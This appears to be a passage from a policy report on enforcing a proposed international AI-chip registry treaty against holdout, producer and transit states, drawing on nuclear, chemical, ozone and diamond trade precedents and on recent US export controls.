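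In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, on a promise of peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body that works by consensus, and published common guidelines in 1978. They first tried inspecting individual purchases, but decided that this was not enough. In 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect, they agreed to refuse nuclear exports to any state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state unless it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

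The rule had exceptions from the start. Suppliers could honour older contracts, and Russia relied on a 1988 agreement to build two large reactors in India. The group made its biggest exception in September 2008, when it exempted India from the rule after strong American lobbying. In return, India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons and agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty.

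Supporters of the 2008 decision to allow nuclear trade with India, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, argued that India had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology and that some inspection was better than none. Critics pointed out that India was short of uranium, so importing fuel for its inspected reactors could let it save its own uranium for weapons. Similarly, a country outside a chip registry that could import chips for inspected data centers could move its older chips to uninspected work.

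The exemption also removed a reason to join, since India got the trade without membership. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, but China went on building reactors there, saying that an earlier agreement covered them. China had been supplying Pakistan since before the 2008 exemption, but the exemption may have made it harder for other suppliers to object.

South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1990s, only partly because suppliers had refused to sell them nuclear technology. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. Argentina and Brazil, where civilian governments had replaced military ones, accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities in December 1991, some months before suppliers made it a condition of trade. Baker counts five states outside every nuclear non-proliferation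 treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### The A. Q. Khan network

Pakistan shows how a holdout can become a supplier. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked in the Dutch uranium enrichment industry in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs home and ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. He then built a private network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. All three belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they began dealing with him, so their secret purchases broke their commitments under it.

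The network did much of its business in member states. A Sri Lankan businessman, B. S. A. Tahir, handled orders through a computer company in Dubai. He arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian firm, to make centrifuge parts. The firm said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police accepted that it had not known their purpose. In October 2003 officials diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to the Italian port of Taranto and found Malaysian-made centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

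Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but neither belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group or yet had a modern export control law. Their governments accounted for their own nuclear material, of which they had almost none, and had little reason to watch machine shops and trading firms. A chip treaty that checked only how many chips each member owned would similarly miss chips passing through countries that own few themselves.

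### The Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process is a certification scheme for rough diamonds that governments set up to stop rebel armies from using them to fund wars. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, but participants apply it through their own laws. The scheme has banned all trade in rough diamonds with non-participants since it took effect in January 2003, and participants may export them to each other only in sealed containers with a government certificate.

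Almost every country that produces or trades rough diamonds joined the Kimberley Process, and by its own figures its participants account for more than 99 per cent of world production. Participants may trade rough diamonds only with each other, so a country that stayed out had almost nowhere to sell legally. It is less clear whether the scheme achieved its main purpose of stopping diamond sales from funding rebel wars, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone that inspired it ended in 2002, before it started.

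The scheme has had trouble with diamonds that cross a border before anyone certifies them. In 2004 it expelled the Republic of Congo, which was exporting many more diamonds than its mines could produce, probably because of smuggling from neighbouring countries, above all the Democratic Republic of Congo, a much larger producer. The Republic of Congo wanted to return and did so in 2007. In May 2013 the scheme suspended the Central African Republic after rebels seized power there. In 2014 UN investigators estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, out of the country since the suspension. Some went through Cameroon, a participant that could issue valid certificates.

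A certificate records where a diamond entered the system, so an official who accepts a false story about its origin gives it a clean record. AI chips are easier to trace because they come from a few factories and have serial numbers. A smuggled chip could get a clean record in the same way only if the registry let owners add old chips without explaining where they had been. The 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for registering existing clusters would be the obvious time to launder chips from a country that had not joined.

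### The four records compared

| Regime | Denial after declarations began | Did holdouts join? | Main known leaks | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Extended to all exporters | Yes, all by 2009 | Through members | Outsiders that comply |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Tightened for Schedule 2 in 2000 | Nearly all | Unlisted chemicals sold to a non-member | Schedule 3, with a certificate |
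| Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Tightened in 1992 | Most, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | From a non-member, through firms in member states | Old contracts, and India from 2008 |
| Kimberley Process | Total from the start | Nearly all | Through neighbouring participants | Few |

None of these regimes dropped its restrictions on outsiders once members had begun declaring their goods, and three made them stricter. This is a good precedent for having suppliers deny chips to non-members alongside a chip registry, but weaker evidence that denial is necessary, because no regime tried dropping its restrictions. The nuclear suppliers came closest, with a looser rule that they later abandoned.

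Denying trade worked best on states with commercial goals. South Korea wanted to sell electronics and the Republic of Congo wanted to sell diamonds, while Syria and Pakistan wanted weapons and put up with the restrictions. This suggests that a country hoping to build an ordinary AI industry would probably join a chip treaty, but one seeking a military advantage might not.

Most of the known leaks ran through member states, but that is weak evidence that outsiders don't matter, because these treaties had few outsiders left and the bans kept them from buying much. Where members could trade with outsiders more freely, smugglers used the outsiders. The convention on endangered species, CITES, lets members accept equivalent documents from non-members, and de Anzizu recounts how wildlife traders used non-members to make forbidden goods look legal. In 1994 the members decided to accept such documents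 only from states that had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible.

Exemptions for non-members did the least harm when the non-member had to follow the same rules as members and someone checked that it did. Under the Montreal Protocol, a meeting of the members decides whether a non-member complies. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste lets each member make its own agreement with a non-member, provided the standards are equivalent, and de Anzizu calls the lack of central control a weakness. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India by relaxing the requirement itself. MIRI's draft puts sales to non-members under central control but doesn't require them to meet members' standards.

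Trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export bans and unequal treatment of members, but the OECD found in 1997 that no dispute over an environmental treaty's trade clause had gone to formal dispute settlement. The WTO gave the Kimberley Process a waiver in 2003. A government that bans chip sales to countries outside the treaty would probably rely on the national security exception rather than a waiver.

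### Where AI chips differ

The concentrated supply chain is the strongest reason to think denial would work better for chips. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Khan could get a Malaysian engineering firm to make centrifuge parts, but no such firm could make an H100. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans gained force only as more countries joined, whereas a few chip suppliers could cut off most holdouts from the start.

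Chips also lose their commercial value within a few years, whereas a reactor runs for decades and a diamond lasts indefinitely, so one purchase of either can be enough. A holdout that wants a competitive AI industry has to keep buying chips, and each purchase gives suppliers another chance to refuse. This advantage mostly disappears under a low, fixed training limit, because older chips could still be used to exceed it.

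The large civilian market for AI chips makes it harder to keep denying them to non-members. The chemical weapons treaty applied its mildest trade rule to chemicals in heavy industrial use, such as phosgene. AI chips have similar civilian importance, so negotiators would come under pressure to treat them the same way, even though people who fear superintelligence think the chips are at least as dangerous as sarin.

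CFCs also had a large market. The OECD quotes an estimate that in 1987 American goods and services worth $28 billion a year involved them. Industry found substitutes faster and more cheaply than expected, after insisting that it had no acceptable ones, and the Multilateral Fund helped poorer countries to switch. Nobody has a substitute for AI chips that would be useful to a holdout and harmless to the treaty. The closest option is probably to let holdouts rent members' computers under supervision.

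The ozone treaty could also tolerate much more smuggling than a strict limit on training runs. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total tonnage released, so the treaty still prevented most of the harm if smugglers kept 5 per cent of the trade going. Smuggling 5 per cent of AI chips could supply enough for a banned run.

Finally, nuclear inspectors and atmospheric scientists have physical evidence besides records, because enrichment plants shed uranium particles and CFCs escape into the air. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that air samples from South Korea and Japan suggested that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The treaty had by then required every country to stop making it. Morton (2019), in *Banned CFC emissions tracked to eastern China*, quotes Rigby,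 one of the scientists, as saying that without such measurements "we would have no idea that new production was occurring."

Evidence of new CFC-11 production in eastern China took years to build up. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* estimates that by 2019 the stock of CFC-11 there that had not yet escaped was up to 112,000 tonnes larger than before 2013. Production fell in 2017 and 2018, and the ozone layer probably avoided a substantial delay in its recovery. AI chips release nothing comparable, so a small secret cluster could finish its work before outsiders noticed.

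## What if the holdout makes the chips or the tools?

A holdout that makes its own AI chips doesn't depend on members for new ones, unlike a holdout that only buys them. It can also supply every other state outside the registry, so the members' refusal to sell chips could fail against all of them at once. A.Q. Khan's nuclear customers needed years to turn centrifuge designs into anything useful, whereas a buyer can use AI chips as soon as it can power and cool them.

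If the holdout has its own chip factory, members would have no sales figures and would have to estimate its output from company announcements, satellite pictures and purchases of machinery. No such estimate would be precise enough to enforce MIRI's limit, since the chips in four ordinary servers could finish a banned training run in a year.

### Who controls each step

Several companies usually work on an AI chip. One designs the circuit, and a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, prints it on silicon. A memory maker supplies stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packager joins the memory and the logic chip into one module. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The table gives approximate market shares for 2025.

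| Step | Main companies | States that control it |
|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC (about 70% of all foundry revenue), Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (over half of sales), Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung | Taiwan, United States, South Korea |
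| EUV lithography | ASML (all of it) | Netherlands |
| Other tools and materials | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

China has companies at most of these steps, but they produce at lower quality or on a smaller scale. In 2024 the market researcher TrendForce relayed a report that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could offer foundry services below 7 nanometres. China's largest foundry, SMIC, claimed to have 7-nanometre production, but it lacked economies of scale.

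A registry without Taiwan would fail immediately, because most new AI chips would be made outside it. The absence of the United States would be about as bad, since it designs most of the chips and much of the current system for denying chips to other states depends on its export rules.

South Korea could make complete AI chips for other holdouts, not only the memory it is known for, because Samsung also runs an advanced foundry and packages chips. Samsung already makes some AI chips for foreign designers. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, names Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the Chinese company Baidu, among Samsung's customers.

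The Netherlands and Japan could do damage more slowly, by equipping a chip factory in another holdout. The factory would take years to build, but it could produce chips for much longer than any shipment of them would last. Members could probably tolerate a few months' delay before either country joined, as long as it sold no tools in the meantime. If either refused for good, members would have to stop its tool exports by other means.

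Treaty members would have some leverage over a holdout that makes chips or tools, because no country can make the newest chips alone. The Dutch company ASML's EUV machines use mirrors from Germany and a light source from ASML's factory in San Diego. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an estimate that a typical chip's inputs could cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches the customer.

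### Taiwan: willing, perhaps, but unable to sign

Scher and colleagues want to copy the arrangement that lets inspectors into Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan would not sign the chip treaty, but it would declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept both routine and challenge inspections.

Taipei's government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 as the government of China. In 1971 Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations, and Taiwan soon lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors kept visiting under an agreement among Taipei, Washington and the agency. The inspections alone didn't stop Taiwan from pursuing research towards a bomb in the 1970s and 1980s. It gave up that research for good in 1988, after a senior scientist defected to the United States and Washington made Taipei close a research reactor.

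Washington could insist because Taiwan relied on it for nuclear fuel and protection. With chips, the dependence is mutual. Taiwan's foundries need Dutch, American and Japanese machines, but Nvidia and most of its competitors rely on those foundries to make their chips. Members that cut off Taiwan's supply of tools would soon run short of chips themselves. They could accept that shortage if the treaty were meant to halt frontier AI, but probably not if it were milder.

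MIRI's draft would also need changes before Taiwan could safely accept it. Each member of the Executive Council can veto the Coalition Technical Body's decisions on transfers, so Beijing could block any TSMC shipment. Taiwan would also formally remain a non-member and face the presumption of denial. Negotiators could treat Taiwan as a member for trade purposes, much as the Montreal Protocol let members trade with outsiders that complied. They could also require both Council members to agree before the Body stops a Taiwanese shipment.

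The choice of inspectors would matter too, because American and Chinese inspectors have to be physically present to approve training runs. Taipei might let an international agency's staff into its data centres, as it lets IAEA inspectors into its nuclear facilities, but it would find Chinese officials much harder to accept.

Another precedent is the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a status that did not settle whether it was a state. Because a chip registry mostly concerns goods and shipments, the same status could work there if Beijing again agreed to it.

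### China: a producer that sells mostly at home

Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, estimated that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, in remarks Huawei published after its September 2026 conference. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has independently verified this. Outselling Nvidia in China is also a low bar, because Nvidia's licensed H200 shipments there came to less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

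Huawei's shipments are a better indication of output. Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company has shipped more than 1,000 large AI systems to over 370 customers. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports more than 1,000 deployed "super-nodes" built from the Ascend 910C chip and says the newer Ascend 950 version has entered large-scale use. Both figures come from Huawei.

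Huawei's best-known super-node, the CloudMatrix 384, has 384 chips. If all 1,000 super-nodes are that size, they contain 384,000 chips. The only figures for chip quality are weak ones from Hart (2026), *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, on a minor news site. Hart puts the 910C at 60 to 70 per cent of an H100's speed when running language models, and at about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300 in the low-precision arithmetic that speeds up such work. At 65 per cent of an H100 per chip, one super-node equals about 250 H100s, and all 1,000 equal about 250,000.

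On these assumptions, a single super-node would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks. In a year, the whole fleet could complete nearly eight simultaneous runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Chinese chips may do worse in training than in running models, but even at a quarter of an H100's speed the fleet could complete three. China could therefore break any of the proposed limits with its own chips. Scher and colleagues also argue, on political grounds, that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China.

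If China stayed out, members could still hope to keep its chips from reaching other holdouts. For now, the main limit on those exports is a shortage of chips. Xu said Huawei had no plans for large-scale exports because it could not meet demand at home, though countries with an urgent need might receive limited quantities. ServerNews reports that a few foreign customers already receive some.

Even limited quantities would be too many under MIRI's limit, since one super-node is enough for a banned run. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a foreign buyer would need about 130 super-nodes to finish a banned run in a year. That is an eighth of the number deployed in China and would be hard to overlook. The shortage may also not last. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86 per cent of their home market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Reporter.gr. Once Chinese factories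 have caught up with domestic orders, Beijing could offer AI chips abroad to win allies, and the obvious customers would be states that the treaty's suppliers refuse to serve.

Other Chinese chipmakers are growing from a small base. Biren's revenue rose by nearly 2,000 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Hart, but only to $183.9 million, enough to buy about 6,000 H100s at MIRI's price.

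### Allies that decline or lag

A state can be friendly to the treaty's leading members and still remain outside their agreements. In December 2025 the United States announced Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain. By January 2026 Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, Britain and the United Arab Emirates had signed, and India was expected to follow in February, according to Science|Business. The European Union and the Netherlands had not signed, and it was unclear whether Washington had kept them out or they had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, spoke of "real material policy and philosophical differences" with the EU, particularly over software and AI.

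The missing Dutch signature is probably weak evidence about chip controls. Helberg gave few details of what signatories had to do, and he didn't answer directly when asked whether they would curb exports to China. Julia Hess, who studies the semiconductor industry at the think tank Interface, called the pact largely symbolic. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is a little more concrete, since it includes a promise to cooperate against smuggling.

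The Netherlands has controlled some exports of chipmaking tools since 2023 without being in any such pact. CSIS explains that the EU cannot impose such controls itself, but Article 9 of its export regulation lets member states do so for public security. The Dutch government relied on that article. Japan used a 1949 law to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

The allies have enough legal power to control tools, but their powers are narrower than Washington's. CSIS found that none of them had publicly put Chinese AI and chip companies on a blacklist like the American one. When Japan introduced its licences, it did not presume that it would deny applications. The two countries also left their citizens free to help with advanced chip production in China, which Americans had needed a licence to do since October 2022.

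The Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for joint export controls, is poorly suited to dealing with such a holdout. It needs consensus among its participants, who include Russia, and can take three years to add an item to its lists. Its founding document also rules out measures against any particular state or group of states. A chip treaty would avoid these limits by giving its members a shared obligation of their own.

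The Dutch and Japanese governments announced plans to control exports of chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce its controls until July and the Netherlands until September. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile. In June and July, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022. A treaty that announced a tool ban months in advance would encourage the same rush, and the stockpiled tools would keep producing chips for years. Members should therefore stop deliveries on the day they announce the ban and settle the details afterwards.

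Companies can also move production out of reach of export controls. In 2019 Japan began requiring licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis showing that Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries.

Allied governments hesitate over AI export controls partly because their companies sell a lot to China and Beijing has threatened to retaliate. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States has to acknowledge these uneven costs and offset them. He adds that Washington's wavering over which Nvidia chips China may buy makes it harder to ask allies for sacrifices.

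### Reaching foreign factories through American technology

The United States can partly make up for an ally's refusal with its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the rule can cover a product with no American parts if its maker used American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment was made with either.

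In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American chip. It also told exporters to presume that every tool contains one, so the rule covers practically every such machine in the world, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. A chip counts as American if its maker used American machines, so effectively all chips qualify, as CSIS notes. The rule restricts sales of a specified group of tools to all of China, and restricts sales of nearly all the others only when the buyer is on a list of companies that BIS links to advanced chip production.

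BIS also extended it to South Korean high-bandwidth memory. CSIS saw this as a sign that Washington would offer exemptions to allies that matched its controls and restrict companies from those that did not.

The rule works because companies fear losing American technology and customers. ASML, Samsung and TSMC have a great deal to lose, but Huawei has much less because it has been on an American blacklist since 2019. The rule can therefore stop companies in allied countries from equipping a holdout that makes chips, but it does little to stop the holdout's own toolmakers. A treaty body could not apply the rule, because the rule belongs to the American government, which can change its mind. CSIS reports that China has begun to write similar powers into its own law. If the United States and China led a treaty together, they could put pressure on most suppliers.

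Members could also withhold parts and servicing, which a foundry that relies on imported machines needs to keep running. The United States has tried a milder version on foreign companies' plants in China. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had waivers to bring in American equipment if they met security requirements (Fortune, 2025), but the Commerce Department withdrew the waivers in 2025. *US revokes export exemptions for Samsung, SK Hynix* (Outlook Business) reports that the department would still license what existing plants needed to keep operating, but not upgrades or expansion.

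The same terms could suit a producing holdout. Its factories would keep running, and it would have something to lose if it started exporting AI chips to other holdouts. But the factories would also keep making unregistered chips, so members would have to refuse servicing too if the limit were as low as MIRI's.

### Checking whose chips a foundry makes

A holdout can design AI chips and have a foundry in a member state make them, so members also need to know who a foundry's customers are. The Decoder reports that a chip TSMC made for the Chinese designer Sophgo turned out in 2024 to match one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. Huawei, which could not order from TSMC, seems to have got its chips through another company's order. That November the Commerce Department told TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers advanced chips of the kind used for AI, according to Reuters' *US orders Taiwan Semiconductor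 to stop advanced chip shipments to China* (2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* made this a general rule in January 2025. A foundry or packager has to presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip if it uses 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better and meets certain transistor-count criteria. To overcome the presumption, the company needs a trustworthy statement of what the chip can do from an approved or authorised designer, foundry or packager. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* warned that a chip too weak to need a licence could still be held up if nobody reliable would vouch for it.

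Packagers were the weak point because a Chinese designer could send its chips from TSMC or Samsung to an approved independent packager, which would certify that they fell outside the controls. The November 2026 rule closes most of that route. According to National Law Review, the designer itself generally has to be approved or authorised if it or its parent company is in one of the restricted countries or one of the five Southeast Asian and Latin American countries the rule adds. The rule also requires a licence for covered chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the chips are going.

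Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers headquartered outside Taiwan and two groups of mostly allied countries can't get "authorised" status. Israel is in neither group, so its designers must get "approved" status, which is harder to obtain, or face delays. Israel had signed Pax Silica less than a year earlier.

The effects came within days. Exame reports that TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including smartphone chips, while they applied for licences. The Financial Times expected Washington to approve the consumer chips eventually. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) relays a similar report from Nikkei, and *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) says the reported pause also covers some non-Chinese designers. TSMC has not confirmed the report.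 A source told Nikkei that the delays would hit many start-ups in Asia, because the presumption covers chips for phones and self-driving cars. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes similar worries about Samsung's foundry and South Korea's packaging companies.

This is good evidence that a government can very quickly change what foreign foundries do when only a few companies do the work. A treaty could use the same checkpoint by requiring member foundries to make AI chips only for designers in member states and only for delivery to declared data centres. This would work best against a holdout that has chip designers but no advanced factory. The treaty would also need a quick way to clear ordinary chips, or phone makers would soon lobby against it.

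### How long the pressure lasts

A cut-off would hurt Taiwan and South Korea soonest, since their most advanced factories run on foreign machines. Without foreign parts and engineers, output would probably start to fall within months, and neither country could build its own lithography industry in time to help. But members would face a chip shortage, and they might not be able to endure it for longer than the holdout could endure the cut-off.

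A state with no chip industry would need far longer to become a producer. Scher and colleagues suggest that if governments dismantled the existing chips and supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for advanced AI. A holdout starting from nothing while others withheld tools would face a similar task, though it would have working examples to copy.

China is the hard case, and Huawei's phone chips show how one determined company responded to being cut off. Restrictions on its supply after it launched the Kirin 9000 in 2020 kept phones with Kirin chips off the market for about three years, until August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). Huawei says it has since shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips.

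The setback has lasted longer for AI chips. Kiến Thức reports that China's chipmakers still have no access to EUV machines and must use older lithography. Huawei tries to compensate by stacking circuits in layers and linking many weaker chips together. It says the layered design raised transistor density in its latest phone chip by 53.5 per cent, and it aims to rival the density of 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. These are Huawei's claims about its own products, reported in Global Times, a state newspaper. But Huawei also admits that its individual chips trail Nvidia's and that it can't make enough of them, six years after the restrictions began to affect it.

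Withholding tools has kept Chinese AI chips scarcer and slower than they would have been, and would probably continue to do so for several more years. If Morgan Stanley's forecast is right, the chips will be much less scarce by about 2030. Huawei plans new Ascend chips for 2027, 2028 and 2029, and City News Service reports that the first is three quarters ahead of schedule.

That delay would help a treaty with a high limit more than one with a low limit, because China's existing machines could already exceed a low limit in weeks. Scher and colleagues expect the supply-chain bottlenecks to loosen the longer governments wait, so a treaty that took effect in 2030 could not count on them to constrain Chinese chipmaking as much as they do today.

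## What can be done about states that chips pass through or are rented out from?

A registry depends on some states that make no AI chips and train no large models, because chips change hands in their ports or foreigners rent computing power from their data centres, both of which happen in Malaysia.

### Why a transit state may break no law

Trading hubs make money by importing goods and re-exporting them. To speed this up, many governments set aside free-trade zones, areas at ports and airports that they treat as outside their customs territory. Traders can store, repack, sell and ship goods from there without paying duty, and customs officers often check these goods less closely than ordinary imports. A smuggler can use the stop to break the paper trail, because a crate can leave with a new owner, description and destination.

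American law still applies to a restricted chip after it is resold, but Malaysian officials have no general duty to enforce American law. Until July 2025, a trader in Kuala Lumpur needed no Malaysian permit to send an Nvidia server to Shanghai. World trade rules also favour the trader, because Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade requires governments to let goods in transit pass without unnecessary delays or restrictions. Governments can claim a security exception, but one that sees no threat to its own security has little reason to.

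Malaysia now requires a permit to export, transit or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The permit rule gave customs officers legal grounds to seize the 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October. But Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, so officers have no list of arrivals to compare with the permits. If a smuggler labels servers as electrical components, officers can find them only through an inspection or a tip. In November, 16 months after the permit rule began, the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether any imported chips had left the country.

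The planned disclosure law will fill only part of this gap. It will cover only chips under US export controls, so Huawei's chips would presumably fall outside it. The government does not expect to put the data-centre bill before parliament until 2027, and the trade ministry has no details yet about the data centres' Chinese customers.

Singapore's approach of prosecuting fraud also would not cover a case where a trader told the supplier the truth and the supplier sold anyway. Singapore is more willing to enforce rules that many countries share. Its list of strategic goods follows those of the main multilateral export control groups, although it belongs to none of them. If a chip treaty had broad membership, Singapore might control chip transit under its rules even before joining.

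Cooperation between the governments has also been poor. Singaporean authorities said in November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials in their 2025 investigation, The Straits Times reports. Malaysia's prime minister said that neither Singapore nor the United States had sent his government a formal request about Megaspeed. A shared registry would help even without changes to criminal law, because a customs officer could look up a chip's serial number without waiting for another government to reply.

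One precedent for binding states that have not signed a treaty is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed in 2004 after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. It obliges every state to control the export, transit and re-export of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council could do the same for AI chips if none of its five permanent members used a veto. Many states have been slow to carry out Resolution 1540, so under a similar resolution on chips, inspectors would have a legal argument before states had working customs controls.

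### Moving chips past a non-member

Under MIRI's draft, two member governments and the agency agree on the route for a chip shipment. That route could include a stop in a non-member state, which has no obligations to the agency. The state's customs service could hold the crates, and a freight company there could open them.

The simplest answer is to send chips only through member states. This should be cheap, because AI servers are valuable enough to ship by air and the draft's 14 days' notice leaves time to find a suitable flight. An aircraft could still refuel in a non-member state if the cargo stayed on board.

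Routing rules would have prevented few of the known losses, though. The Gigabyte rack and the 27 Earthmade servers were delivered to Malaysia, the destination on their papers, and then went on to China. If Malaysia were a member, its own registry duties would apply from the moment of delivery, and if it were a holdout, members would normally refuse the sale. Routing rules matter for cargo that only passes through a country, like the servers in the October seizure, which were travelling between two other Asian countries.

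Seals and custody records help inspectors notice a theft quickly. A thousand stolen H100s could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and could complete seven such runs before the next quarterly register. If each carrier had to sign for a sealed container and inspectors at the destination scanned the serial numbers within a day, members would still have most of those 12 days to look for the chips. A thousand H100s fill only 125 servers, so inspectors could check all of them rather than just a sample.

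A seal does nothing once the buyer has opened the container, as the CFC trade through Nepal showed.

Making the last registered owner liable is probably the most useful of these measures, because the owner chooses the carrier and the route. The seller should stay on the register as owner until inspectors confirm that the chips have arrived. The seller would then have to pay if the chips disappeared in a non-member's airport, so sellers and their insurers would avoid risky airports without the agency having to list them.

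The weakness is that a smuggler can buy chips through a company with no assets and abandon it. The TIR system partly solves this problem for road transport. Lorries carry sealed goods across several countries, and a guarantor pays the duty if the goods vanish. A chip treaty could require a similar guarantee, but it would have to match the black-market price, because an owner who forfeits less can still profit. At the April price in China, the guarantee would be about $1 million for a server with eight B300 chips, and honest buyers would bear the cost of providing it.

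If members refused all sales to a non-member hub, their customs officers would also have an easier job. No AI chip made in a member state should then arrive from that hub, except stock bought before the treaty, so officers could hold any they found until someone explained its history.

### Renting chips across a border

A company that cannot buy the best chips can rent them, for example by paying a cloud provider by the hour or leasing a whole cluster for several years. Some data centres offer colocation, in which the operator supplies the building, power and cooling and a tenant installs its own machines. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix is a colocation tenant in Malaysia. A tenant may have customers of its own, and Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, told The Star that colocation operators may know little about who ends up using the computing power.

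The customer works over the internet and downloads the finished model, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 is a file of less than a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Until recently, renting out computing capacity looked legal even when the customer was Chinese. BIS had advised that a company selling such capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service "would not be subject to the EAR", the American export regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that advice as widely cited. Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, has played this down, saying that the largest operators are mostly Western and mainly use the capacity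 themselves. Nobody can check either account, because data centres do not have to tell the government who their users are.

Nvidia limits its cloud partners to 49 per cent Chinese business. That would still let a partner with 10,000 H100s rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies.

Renting out chips is less of a problem than diverting them in one respect, because the provider can close the account and keep the chips. But a strict treaty exists to prevent dangerous models, and closing the account does not recover a model that the customer has already downloaded. Training a model that broke MIRI's limit would also be cheap. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time at the speed MIRI assumes, which would cost roughly $560,000 to $840,000 at $2 to $3 an hour, a typical price in 2025.

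The agency in MIRI's draft can supervise rentals in member states, but it has no access to a data centre in a non-member state, even if the customer comes from a member state. A treaty should therefore require members to forbid their companies from training models in non-member states. Members could enforce this against large companies through audits, but a payment of less than a million dollars would be easy to hide.

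### How American controls followed the chips

The United States has changed its controls on AI chips several times since October 2022. It made the 2023 and 2026 changes because Chinese companies had found ways around the earlier rules. In between, it issued a stricter worldwide rule and then dropped it.

| Date | What the United States did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences mainly for chips going to China and Macau | Buying through other countries |
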